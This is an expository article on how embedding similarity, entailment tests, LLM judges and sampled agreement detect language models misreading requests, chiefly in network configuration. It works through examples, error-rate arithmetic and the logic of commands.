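# Similarity, entailment and self-evaluation checks for misread requests in specialised domains

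## What counts as misreading a request, and how checks look for it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can translate a request in ordinary language into something another computer system can execute, such as a database query, commands for a network switch, or a plan that assigns software to servers. In one branch of this work, which network engineers call intent-based networking, an operator states a goal and software derives the configuration. Every later step depends on this translation. Islam and Calheiros (2026), in *Intent Engine*, warn that a mistranslated request can put a service on the wrong machine, waste resources or disrupt an application.

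A model that misreads a request may produce a valid command that does something other than what the user asked for, without stating anything false. Developers often screen for these errors automatically by comparing the output with the request as numerical vectors, testing whether one text follows from the other, or asking a language model to grade the result. They can also have the model translate the request several times and measure how much the results agree.

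### Wrong facts and wrong readings

A reader can check whether a reference in a scientific paper is fabricated by looking it up. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested automatic checkers on this task in *HALLMARK*. Lookup is imperfect because real papers are often missing from one database or another, but whether a paper exists has a definite answer.

No database records what a user meant. Hao, Yu and You (2025) say in *Beyond Facts* that researchers can detect factual errors by searching for evidence, but that failures to do what the query asked are harder to detect. They call these failures "intent hallucination" and built a benchmark, FaithQA, to provoke them.

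The following request is an invented example:

> Run the billing service on an edge node with at least 50 GB of storage and keep CPU use below 40%.

An edge node is a server close to the users, as opposed to one in a central data centre. A model could read the request in these four ways, among others:

| Reading | Requirements the model acts on | Difference from the request |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | edge node; storage of at least 50 GB; CPU use below 40% | none |
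| Omission | edge node; storage of at least 50 GB | the CPU limit is missing |
| Invention | edge node; storage of at least 50 GB; CPU use below 40%; region: EU | a region is added |
| Wrong value | edge node; storage of at least 50 GB; CPU use above 40% | the CPU limit points the wrong way |

An engineer could write all four as valid configurations, and no one could refute any of them with an encyclopedia. The wrong-value reading keeps every number in the request.

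Real systems make errors much like these. Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026), in *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, gave ten small models requests to place services on a cluster of six machines. One request was to place a service and keep CPU use below 40%, and a model added a requirement that the service run on the edge, which the operator had not mentioned. Another request was for at least 50 GB of storage on the node with the lowest memory use. The model had to read the memory figure, 34.27%, from a status report on the cluster, but it wrote 18.0%, which was the correct node's storage use.

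*LLM-Driven Intent-Based Privacy-Aware Orchestration Across the Cloud-Edge Continuum* (2026) reports omissions in a test of a similar system. When one sentence combined several conditions on placement, routing and data type, the model often satisfied only the first. When told to keep health data in the EU, the same system wrote the region label "eu_region", which did not exist in the cluster. A lookup in the cluster's list of labels can catch this error, but not the unrequested edge placement, because edge nodes do exist.

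### A definition, and where it gets difficult

A misreading is a difference between the requirements in the request and the requirements the model acted on. Hao and colleagues write C(q) for the set of constraints in a query q and Ĉ(q) for the set on which the model conditions its response. The model has omitted any requirement that is in C(q) but not in Ĉ(q), and invented any that is in Ĉ(q) but not in C(q). A wrong value counts as both an omission and an invention, because the model has replaced the right requirement with a different one about the same property.

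The three kinds were used earlier in the opposite task, turning data into text. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (2020) describes a classifier trained to label a generated text as accurate or as containing an omission, a repetition, a hallucination or a value error. Ahmed and colleagues likewise speak of a "wrong, missing, or invented" requirement. When comparing sets, they count a requirement as correct only if its type, metric, comparison sign, qualifier (such as "lowest"), value and unit all match the expected ones, so "less than 40%" is an error if the expected requirement is "at most 40%".

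Deciding what belongs in the first set is harder, because people leave requirements out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements from a prompt, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Even experienced operators tend to omit details such as the maintenance window or how much of the network a change may affect, according to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of language models in network operations. The billing request is also underspecified, since it does not say whether CPU use must stay below 40% at every moment or on average, or which edge node to choose if several qualify.

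A model that fills a gap in a request often does what the user wants. Yang and colleagues tested three models on trip advice, code explanation and product descriptions, leaving some requirements out of the prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as a weather warning, the share fell to 22.9%. An addition is therefore an error only if nothing supports it. Ahmed and colleagues treat a requirement as unsupported if it isn't backed by the request, its numbers or the state of the cluster.

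The rule is workable, but it relies on the text of the request, which may not match what the operator meant. If the company's policy is to keep customer data in the EU, the region added in the billing example may be exactly what the operator intended, but a check based only on the request can't establish that. The rule can also miss a misreading when a model follows an operator's careless wording to the letter and gets the intention wrong.

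Researchers also disagree about whether a misreading is a hallucination, the usual word for made-up output. Alansari and Luqman's survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), includes "instruction inconsistency" as a type of hallucination and gives the example of a model that writes a full paragraph when the user wanted one sentence. *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (2024) also includes conflicts with the task's requirements, which made up 43.53% of the hallucinations it found, and puts conflicts with factual knowledge in a separate category. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, would reserve the word for output that implies something false about a stated reference, such as a source document or the contents of a web page. They would call it an instruction-following error if a program read the page correctly but ignored its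 goal.

Hallucination rates depend on which errors a study counts as hallucination. Islam and Calheiros, and later Ahmed and colleagues, measured hallucination on the same 716 placement requests, but their rates aren't comparable because they counted different errors. Islam and Calheiros counted unsupported requirements, wrong or missing values, and badly formed output. Ahmed and colleagues counted only unsupported requirements and values, so their rate would not include a dropped CPU limit.

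### What each check takes in and gives out

Embedding similarity scores how close two texts are with a single number. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a formula measures how close the two vectors lie. The usual formula is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The method assumes that a faithful output should lie close to its source, as Alansari and Luqman explain. A developer picks a threshold and flags every reading that scores below it. The score is symmetric, as *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) notes in proposing a similarity measure of this type to replace entailment scores. Because swapping the two texts doesn't change the score, it cannot show on its own whether the reading has lost a requirement or gained one.

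An entailment test also takes two texts, but their order matters because one is the premise and the other the hypothesis. A classifier estimates the probabilities that the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, ran such a classifier in both directions between a set of data and the text generated from it, which let them tell omissions from additions. With a perfect classifier, the same method would sort the billing readings. The reading with the omission follows from the request, since it demands less, but the request does not follow from that reading. The request follows from the reading with the added region, but that reading does not follow from the request. "CPU use above 40%" contradicts the request in both directions.

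A judge takes in a prompt with the request, the reading and grading instructions, and outputs text giving a yes or no or a mark on a scale, perhaps with reasons. The developer can ask for one overall grade or for a verdict on each requirement. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate validator for every requirement, some as short programs and others as prompts to a language model. The judge may be a different model from the one that produced the reading. If it is the same one, the procedure is self-evaluation. In either case, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) warns, judges inherit the failings of the judging model, and people must calibrate them before anyone can trust them.

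Sampled agreement takes in several readings of one request, all from the same model, and gives out a measure of how much they vary. Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, draw K configurations, group the identical ones, and write p(c) for the share of the sample that falls in group c. Their uncertainty score is

U = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / log K

which is 0 when all K configurations are identical and 1 when all differ. Suppose a model translates the billing request five times, four times correctly and once without the CPU limit. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and U comes to about 0.31. If all five lack the CPU limit, U is 0, the same as for five correct readings. Alsamarneh and Alhussein acknowledge this: agreement cannot reveal an error that the model makes consistently.

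Grouping answers by identical wording works for switch commands but not for free text, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore group two answers together when each entails the other. Alansari and Luqman describe a further variant that rephrases the question between samples, so that the measure also detects sensitivity to wording.

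### Why a live system has no reference answer

In a test, experts can decide the correct reading in advance. Islam and Calheiros did this for their 716 requests. The reference answer is a set of requirements for 521 of them and an empty set for the other 195, which are ambiguous, contradictory, malformed or impossible to serve. A model can then be scored by comparing its sets with the reference sets.

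None of the four checks requires a reference answer. Embedding similarity and the entailment test need a second text, but this can be either the reference answer or the request itself. A judge can grade with or without a reference answer in its prompt. Sampled agreement compares readings only with one another. Once the system is in use, there are no reference answers, because nobody has yet written down the correct reading of a new request. A check's good results with reference answers therefore don't show how well it will work with only the request.

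Syntax checkers do not test whether a request was understood correctly. Alsamarneh and Alhussein give two commands for a network switch that differ by one character. One ends in "mac-limit 10", which allows up to ten devices on a port, and the other ends in "mac-limit 1", which allows one. Both are well formed, and whether either is right depends on what the operator wants.

### Error rates, and how many flags are right

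A check's detection rate is the share of misreadings that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct readings that it flags. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a check could detect every misreading by flagging every reading. Among the citation checkers that Kim and colleagues tested, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the bad references but also flagged 70% of the good ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% of the bad references and flagged 5% of the good ones.

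Most checks produce a score, and both rates depend on where the developer sets the threshold. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds in one figure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods, uses it as the primary measure. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) explains AUROC as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose a check gives the correct billing reading a risk score of 0.2, the invention 0.7, the omission 0.5 and the wrong value 0.1. Two of the three misreadings score above the correct reading, so AUROC is 0.67.

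A value of 1 means the score separates correct from incorrect outputs perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Below 0.5, correct outputs tend to get higher risk scores than incorrect ones. Farquhar and colleagues averaged 0.79 with their version of sampled agreement, but they tested it on factual questions and arithmetic problems, not on configuration requests. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) found values below 0.5 for three of six methods, including a judge, on answers from very small models.

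AUROC does not tell an operator how many flags will be right. That depends on how common misreadings are. Suppose a system handles 1,000 requests and misreads 50 of them, and a check has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Read correctly | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The check raises 140 flags, of which 45 (32%) are right. A reviewer has to look through 95 correct readings to find those 45 misreadings, and the check misses another 5. Catching all 50 would raise the share of correct flags only to 34%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% instead would raise it to about 83%.

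The figure of 50 in 1,000 is an assumption, and it is low for small models. The best configuration that Ahmed and colleagues tested matched the reference answer exactly on 87.9% of valid requests, so about 12% had some error. If 120 requests in 1,000 were misread, 55% of the same check's flags would be correct. With a more accurate translator, there are fewer misreadings to find, but a smaller share of the flags are correct.

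Kim and colleagues worked through a real case of this kind, assuming that 2% of the references submitted to a conference are fabricated or wrong. At that rate, only about 16% of the flags from the best independent checker would be right, and fewer than one in 35 of those from the most aggressive checker. The same arithmetic applies to misread requests, but there is no reason to expect the same detection and false alarm rates, because these rates are for citations, where a checker has something to look up.

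## Why embedding similarity can miss a wrong reading

### From a text to a score

The embedding model in a similarity check is usually a neural network called a sentence encoder. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. It then revises each vector over several rounds using the other tokens, so "node" gets a different vector in a sentence about servers than in one about lymph glands. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) describes the operation behind this, self-attention, as weighting each token in relation to the others. Finally, the encoder combines the token vectors into one, often by averaging them. This vector has the same length, such as 768 numbers, whether the text is a short command or a full page.

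Written out entry by entry, the cosine for two vectors u and v is:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions.

Developers train encoders to produce similar embeddings for texts that people judge to be similar, and people judge similarity largely by topic. The STS Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs with human ratings, is a standard test of encoders. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) explains these ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Two sentences get 0.2 if they are on the same topic but not equivalent, and 0.6 if they are roughly equivalent but some important information differs or is missing. A reading of the billing request that omits its CPU limit should therefore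 get about 0.6, and an encoder that gives it that score is working as intended.

Matching texts by topic is useful for search engines. Someone looking for CPU limits on edge nodes wants documents on that subject, including documents that make opposite claims about them. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually train and test search encoders so that texts that share topics or content words lie closer together than texts that don't. Similarity of topic is not enough to detect misreadings, because nearly every misreading is on the right topic.

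### One word in twenty

A toy calculation shows how little one word can affect an embedding. Suppose an encoder only averages word vectors. A request has 20 words, each with a vector of length 1, and their mean has length 0.7. Replacing a word with vector w by one with vector w′ moves the mean by (w′ − w)/20. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, when they point in opposite directions, so the mean moves by at most 2/20 = 0.1, or one-seventh of its original length.

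Moving the tip of a vector of length 0.7 by 0.1 turns it by at most about 8.2 degrees, the angle whose sine is 0.1/0.7. The similarity score therefore cannot fall below the cosine of that angle, about 0.99, whatever the new word is. Replacing "below" with "above" would probably lower the score even less, since words that appear in similar sentences tend to have similar vectors.

The effect grows with the length of the text. If the mean again has length 0.7, the lowest possible score after one word is replaced is 0.82 for a text of five words and 0.9996 for a text of 100. An average also ignores word order. "Copy the backup from server A to server B" and "copy the backup from server B to server A" contain the same words, so their cosine would be exactly 1.

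Real encoders use self-attention, so changing "below" to "above" also changes the vectors of "CPU" and "40%", and the limit of 0.99 does not apply. The toy encoder, a plain average, is still a fair approximation for short phrases. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) reports that adding the vectors of "red" and "ball" predicts the vector of "red ball" almost as well as the best method it tried. Ralev and colleagues also adapt a proof about encoders for images and captions to give a theoretical reason to expect something similar in longer texts. If a text's vector has to stay close to each of the things the text mentions, it is pushed towards their sum, which is the same in any order. Experiments are needed to show how far real encoders avoid this.

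### Tests with negation, numbers and swapped roles

In Cao's example, people rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and its paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", as almost identical in meaning, at 0.96. But eight of nine encoders put the original closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. For example, bge-base scored the paraphrase 0.88 and the negation 0.96.

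The results were better over the whole test set. Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated at 0.8 or higher and tested whether eight recent encoders scored the paraphrase as more similar to the original than a negated copy. They did so 77% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. On a harder set that mixes negations with antonyms, where guessing would give 33%, the same encoders averaged 59%. Larger encoders built from language models varied widely on the harder set, with one scoring 82% and two others 59% and 55%.

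The problem is worse in long sentences, as the toy calculation suggests. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a 44-word sentence about grants which says that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. A reference answer does not remove the problem. In an example from *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), a reference answer and its negation were the second most similar pair among the texts compared.

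Embedding models have even more trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) built their test from questions that people in finance had asked a database, such as which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200. Each question came with two answers that differed only in the number, for example 220 and 180, and the encoder had to place the question closer to the answer that met the condition. Thirteen encoders averaged 54% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was noticeably higher on "above" questions than on "below" questions. It also depended on how the number was written, ranging from 62% for decimals such as 0.8 to chance for four-digit integers.

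This test is stricter than some checks on readings require. To pass it, an encoder must represent the fact that 220 exceeds 200, whereas a checker may only need to detect that 40% has become 80%. Another experiment by Deng and colleagues is closer to this second task. They wrote 1,000 copies of a sentence about a shareholder, with the holding running from 1 to 1,000, and compared neighbouring copies using one large encoder. The cosines were close to 1, and higher than those between the bare numbers, because the surrounding sentence determined most of the vector.

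Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, altered one aspect of an English sentence and tested whether an encoder placed a translation of the original closer to the original than to the altered version. Across 14 encoders with fewer than 600 million parameters, negation was the easiest change to detect. Swapping who did what to whom was harder, as was replacing a word with its antonym or with a broader term, such as "penguin" with "bird". A configuration that specifies any node when the operator asked for an edge node also substitutes a broader term. Accuracy was about 15% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, although only one sentence in each paragraph had changed. The averages include many languages with little training data, so they understate what the encoders can do in English, but the order of difficulty is still informative.

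Developers can train an encoder to recognise such near-misses. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) does this with negated and hedged sentences written by a language model. Ralev and colleagues tested similar training on four encoders, comparing versions trained with and without altered sentences that the encoder should keep apart from the originals. The altered sentences helped the encoders distinguish negations and spatial reversals, but helped less clearly with swapped roles. Search quality fell by 8–9% for three of the encoders and by 40% for the fourth. A developer who needs the encoder only for checking could accept the loss in search quality, but not the remaining weakness on swapped roles.

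### A check on rewritten instructions

The evidence closest to misread requests comes from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), which audits a check from a working system where software agents rewrite instructions. The check flags a rewritten instruction if its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.60. Frias ran it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that preserved it.

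The check flagged none of the 71, so its detection rate and false alarm rate were both 0%. One rewrite it passed, with a cosine of 0.96, changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness. A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because the altered instructions scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and the faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99. Even with a threshold chosen on the test data, the average of the detection rate and the share of faithful rewrites passed was at most 58%, where chance is 50%.

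Frias also reports AUROC for different kinds of change, on a first set of instructions and on a second set written in a separate session:

| Change to the instruction | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Negation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The embedding similarity check detected deleted constraints no better than chance. It did far worse than chance on wrong values, nearly always rating the rewrite with the wrong quantity as closer to the original than the faithful rewrite. The check did not do worst on negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings.

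Frias attributes this to wording. Reversing an instruction usually takes one or two words, while a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly all of them. Frias therefore wrote another set in which reversals and paraphrases shared the same proportion of words with the original. On this set, the two strongest encoders reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, so their vectors do carry information about reversals. The encoder in the audited system stayed near chance. When Frias put one of the two strong encoders into the check and tested it on the ordinary rewrites, the check did no better than chance because word overlap was no longer matched.

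These experiments are small. The matched set has ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording. A language model wrote the texts, one annotator labelled the pairs, and only one deployed system was audited end to end. The experiments show that a check of this type can fail completely, but they don't measure how often such checks fail.

### Correct readings in a different form

A similarity check can also flag a correct reading. Across nine encoder set-ups and 20 original sentences, Frias found that a faithful restatement in new words always moved the vector further than a reversal did, by a factor of between 2.6 and 10.3. The cause was again wording, as the reversal moved the vector further in 29 of 36 comparisons when the proportion of shared words was held equal.

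A translator from requests to configurations produces the unfavourable case every time, since its output looks nothing like a sentence. The billing request could become this JSON, a format of labelled fields that many programs read:

`{"service": "billing", "node_type": "edge", "storage_min_gb": 50, "cpu_max_pct": 40}`

One measure of shared wording divides the number of distinct words two texts have in common by the number of distinct words across both. The request, "Run the billing service on an edge node with at least 50 GB of storage and keep CPU use below 40%", has 21 distinct words. The correct JSON configuration shares 9 of them and adds 4, which gives 9/25, or 0.36. The request with "below" changed to "above" shares 20 and adds 1, which gives 20/22, or 0.91. If the encoder's score follows wording, the sentence with the wrong CPU limit will score higher than the correct configuration.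 The measure doesn't help to compare JSON configurations either, because a version with "cpu_min_pct" in place of "cpu_max_pct" shares the same nine words with the request.

This calculation uses words rather than vectors, and Frias did not test JSON or database queries. An encoder trained on plenty of code may handle the difference in form better than the example suggests. A developer could also have a model turn the configuration back into a sentence before comparing, but the one-word errors would then be as hard to find as before.

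In any case, the developer would have to set a new threshold for each encoder and each output format. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) compared six common encoders on the same sentence pairs. A cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a human similarity rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another.

### Comparing answers with one another

A system can avoid the difference in form by comparing outputs only with other outputs. *CHECKEMBED* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case for embeddings by taking this approach. The method asks a model the same question several times, turns each whole answer into one vector, and computes the cosine similarity of every pair. If the average is very high, for instance above 0.9, and the scores vary little, it treats the answers as reliable. This is a form of sampled agreement that uses embeddings, rather than exact match or an entailment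 test, to determine whether two answers agree.

Besta and colleagues first tested whether their encoders, several with around 7 billion parameters, could distinguish pairs of passages that look alike but differ greatly in meaning from pairs that look different but mean much the same. The scores of the two groups hardly overlapped. This result is better than the studies of negation and numbers would suggest, but the passages differed far more in meaning than two requests that differ by one word.

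A further test used 238 machine-written biographies in which people had marked each sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or badly inaccurate. The rank correlation between the method's scores and the human marks reached 0.76 with the best encoders. An earlier method that tests entailment between sampled texts reached 0.74 and took more than 30 times as long to run. GPT-4o as a judge reached 0.39. However, these errors concern facts about people's lives, and a model that doesn't know such a fact tends to give different answers from one sample to the next.

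The tests on legal documents are closer to reading requests. Besta and colleagues asked a model ten times to extract the defined terms from a contract, and compared the results with an expert's list. In the examples they show, answers that agreed closely with one another were also close to the expert's. Some of the very low-scoring answers listed only one term, so the method did expose large omissions.

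Small errors were harder to detect. A model wrote summaries of legal articles with between one and ten deliberate mistakes, and the scores fell clearly only when a summary had more than five. On scientific descriptions a single mistake was enough, so the result depends heavily on the kind of text. A misread configuration may contain one mistake in a few dozen words, and by the toy calculation, five readings that differ in a single word would easily have an average similarity above 0.9. Like other checks that compare sampled answers, the method also misses a mistake that all five readings share.

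Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025), in *Hallucination Detection*, use distances between embeddings to test whether a new answer lies at distances typical of hallucinated answers or of genuine ones, rather than whether answers to one question agree. To get examples of both, they put 64 questions about events between September 2022 and September 2023 to two small models. They labelled all of Llama 2's answers as hallucinated because its training data ended before those events, and all of Llama 3's as genuine because its data covered them.

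The detector reduces each answer to between one and ten keywords and turns these into a vector. It measures the distance from a new answer to every labelled example, then picks the class whose typical distances best match the new ones. The best setting classified 66% of new answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Other settings in the same comparison ranged from 47% to 63%. Ricco and colleagues rank this result second among eleven methods, but the figures for the other ten come from a different set of questions.

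The larger difficulty is that every answer labelled "hallucinated" came from one model and every answer labelled "genuine" from the other, so the detector may have learned to recognise the two models' vocabularies. Ricco and colleagues acknowledge that some of Llama 3's answers were probably wrong too. The new answers were to the same 64 questions, so they do not show whether the detector works on other topics, and Alansari and Luqman warn that embedding-based detectors can lose accuracy outside the domain they were built for. A simpler objection to using the detector on requests is that its best setting kept one keyword per answer, and no single keyword can show whether CPU use has to stay above or below 40%.

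### Scores and errors on comic pages

Neither of these detectors needs a reference answer. Driggers-Ellis, Tibrewal and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Similarity is a Spurious Measure of Comic Understanding*, had a reference answer for every item and still found cosine similarity a poor guide. They asked six small vision-language models (7 to 9 billion parameters), which take in images as well as text, to describe pages of old comic books for readers who cannot see them. The researchers wrote their own description of each of 149 pages and used BERT, an encoder from 2018, to compare it with each model's description. They also read the descriptions that five of the models gave for every fifth page, 31 pages in all, and recorded the errors.

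| Model | Average cosine with the reference | Pages with wrong objects or scenery | Pages with wrong characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.85 | 35% | 45% |
| Idefics3 | 0.85 | 58% | 29% |
| LLaVa-1.6 | 0.84 | 77% | 42% |
| CogVLM | 0.84 | 65% | 45% |
| MiniCPM | 0.78 | 100% | 100% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.72 | not counted | not counted |

MiniCPM described the wrong scenery and characters on every page in the sample, yet its cosine similarity was only 0.07 below the best score. Its prose was fluent, and a blind reader would have no reason to doubt it. InstructBLIP mostly repeated its instructions, added one sentence of description, and still scored 0.72. A similarity check on requests could fail in much the same way, because an output that merely echoes the request would score as very similar to it.

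Driggers-Ellis and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity correlates weakly with quality, but their figures suggest a stronger relationship. The two worst models have the two lowest cosines, and ranking the others by cosine gives the same order as ranking them by scenery errors, except that LLaVa-1.6 and CogVLM swap places. However, the cosines don't reflect the size of the differences in quality. LLaVa-1.6 got the scenery wrong on more than twice as many pages as Qwen2.5, yet their cosines differ by only 0.01.

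The comparison has other limits. Driggers-Ellis and colleagues calculated no correlation coefficient, and five models would be too few for a reliable one. The cosines are averages over 149 pages while the error counts come from 31, so the study does not test whether a low score on a particular page goes with errors on that page, as a checker would require. The people who wrote the reference descriptions also judged the models, and nobody outside the team reviewed the descriptions or the judgements. The study also does not report the cosine between a reference and a description of an unrelated page, which would show how much of MiniCPM's 0.78 any description of a comic would get.

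## Why entailment tests fit instructions imperfectly

Unlike similarity scores, entailment tests can in principle distinguish an omission from an invention. However, researchers built these tests for statements, and a request is a command.

### A test built for statements

Computer scientists call the task natural language inference, and most papers name its three verdicts entailment, contradiction and neutral. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) uses "must be true", "must be false" and "cannot be determined". If the premise is "John did not visit Paris", then "John visited Paris" is a contradiction and "John visited Rome" is neutral.

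Developers train entailment classifiers on sentence pairs that people have labelled. For one set of news sentences in *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019), five people decided whether, given the first sentence of each pair, the second was definitely true, definitely false or not inferable. The usual standard is ordinary reading, which is looser than logical proof. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020) quotes an early definition under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The reader may draw on common background knowledge.

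These definitions all depend on the hypothesis being true or false. "Keep CPU use below 40%" is neither.

### Commands and the conditions that satisfy them

*Norms, Normative Utterances, and Normative Propositions* (Hilpinen, 2006) describes a problem with entailment between commands that Jørgen Jørgensen posed in the 1930s. A conclusion follows from its premises if it cannot be false when they are true. Commands are never true or false, so no command should follow from another. Yet "Love your neighbour" does seem to follow from "Love your neighbour as yourself" and "Love yourself". The philosopher Alf Ross named this conflict Jørgensen's dilemma.

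One way to apply entailment to commands is to replace truth with satisfaction. Albert Hofstadter and J. C. C. McKinsey proposed in 1939 that a command is satisfied if what it commands is the case. Command B then follows from command A if every outcome that satisfies A also satisfies B. For example, "Keep CPU use below 40%" follows from "Keep CPU use below 30%".

Jørgensen preferred to pair each command with a statement and apply ordinary logic to the statements. Hilpinen describes two ways to do this. "Risto, close the door" can become "Risto closes the door", which describes the result, or "Someone is commanding that Risto close the door", which describes the act of commanding. A developer can likewise turn the billing request into "The billing service runs on an edge node" or "The user wants the billing service to run on an edge node", and a classifier can process either statement.

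When an instruction is rewritten as a statement for an entailment test, describing the result is safer than describing what the user wants. "CPU use stays below 40%" and "CPU use stays above 40%" cannot both be true. But "The user wants CPU use below 40%" does not strictly contradict "The user wants CPU use above 40%", because a confused user can want both. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin made the same point about law, where a legislator can issue two incompatible norms. A classifier trained on how people ordinarily read sentences will probably label the second pair a contradiction anyway.

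Some philosophers think that commands have no logic. *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* takes this view, but accepts that people can reason about what ought to be done according to given commands. Such reasoning is enough for checking readings of a request, because the check only has to compare descriptions of what the user asked for.

Entailment is harder to define in terms of satisfaction when commands have conditions. Vranas (2010), in *Imperatives, Logic of*, gives the example "If your GRE score is at least 600, apply" (the GRE is an admissions test). Intuitively, this command entails the same command with a threshold of 700, but not with a threshold of 500. If a command counts as satisfied only when its condition holds and the person acts, the original entails the 500 version but not the 700 version.

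The same thing happens with a rule for a server cluster, "If CPU use exceeds 80%, add a server". Every outcome that satisfies it has CPU use above 80% and a new server, so it also satisfies "If CPU use exceeds 70%, add a server". A check based on satisfaction would therefore accept a reading that starts servers the operator did not ask for. The statement "Whenever CPU use exceeds 80%, the system adds a server" avoids this problem because it implies the same rule for 90% but not for 70%. But it also implies that CPU use is at most 80% whenever the system adds no server, and a program could make that true by slowing the service down. Vranas objects to a similar repair for the same reason.

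### Which text is the premise

For requests without conditions, satisfaction works well and makes the effect of direction easy to see. Write S(x) for the set of outcomes that satisfy x. A request R entails a reading H if S(R) ⊆ S(H), that is, if every outcome that satisfies the request also satisfies the reading. Dropping a requirement enlarges the set, and adding one usually shrinks it. A perfect classifier would give these results for the billing request:

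| Reading | Request entails reading | Reading entails request |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes |
| CPU limit dropped | yes | no |
| Region: EU added | no | yes |
| At least 60 GB instead of 50 GB | no | yes |
| At least 40 GB instead of 50 GB | yes | no |
| CPU use above 40% | no | no |

When the request is the premise, the test passes readings that demand less, such as the one without the CPU limit. Ross found a puzzle of this kind in 1941. Anyone who satisfies "Post the letter" also satisfies "Post the letter or burn it", but few people would say that the second command follows from the first. Vranas argues that intuitions about this case conflict and that nobody can resolve the conflict. To an operator, though, a system that takes "run on an edge node" to mean "run on an edge node or in the central data centre" has clearly misread the request, yet this test would pass the reading.

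When the reading is the premise, the test passes readings that demand more than the request, such as the silent change from 50 GB to 60 GB. A developer might accept this, since any outcome that satisfies a stricter reading also satisfies the request. However, the system would reject a suitable node with 55 GB, and if no edge node had 60 GB free, it would refuse a request that it could have served. By strict logic, the test also passes a contradictory reading, such as one that demands CPU use both below 40% and above 60%. No outcome satisfies that reading, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so the reading entails the request.

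Chen and Eger (2022) point out in *MENLI* that the direction to test depends on the task. A summary should follow from its source, but the reverse is not required, whereas a translation and a reference translation should entail each other. A configuration is more like a translation, because it must preserve every requirement. Testing in both directions catches the omission, the invention and the change to 60 GB. In formal mathematics, researchers can run the two-way test with the proof checker Lean instead of a classifier.

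### Defaults that a specialist would add

Testing entailment in both directions also flags readings that a specialist would approve. An engineer who sets up the billing service might configure it to restart after a crash and encrypt its traffic, even though the request mentions neither. These settings do not follow from the request, so the test flags them as it flags the added region.

The everyday definition of entailment lets the reader use background knowledge, but only common knowledge, so it excludes defaults that only network engineers take for granted. Classifiers also do badly on everyday implications. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) trained a large model on each of four standard inference datasets and tested whether it recognised explicit and implied entailments. Accuracy on the explicit ones was very high, but most versions scored around 50% on the implied ones, no better than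 guessing. The version trained on the ANLI dataset did better, though it was still noticeably worse on implied entailments than on explicit ones.

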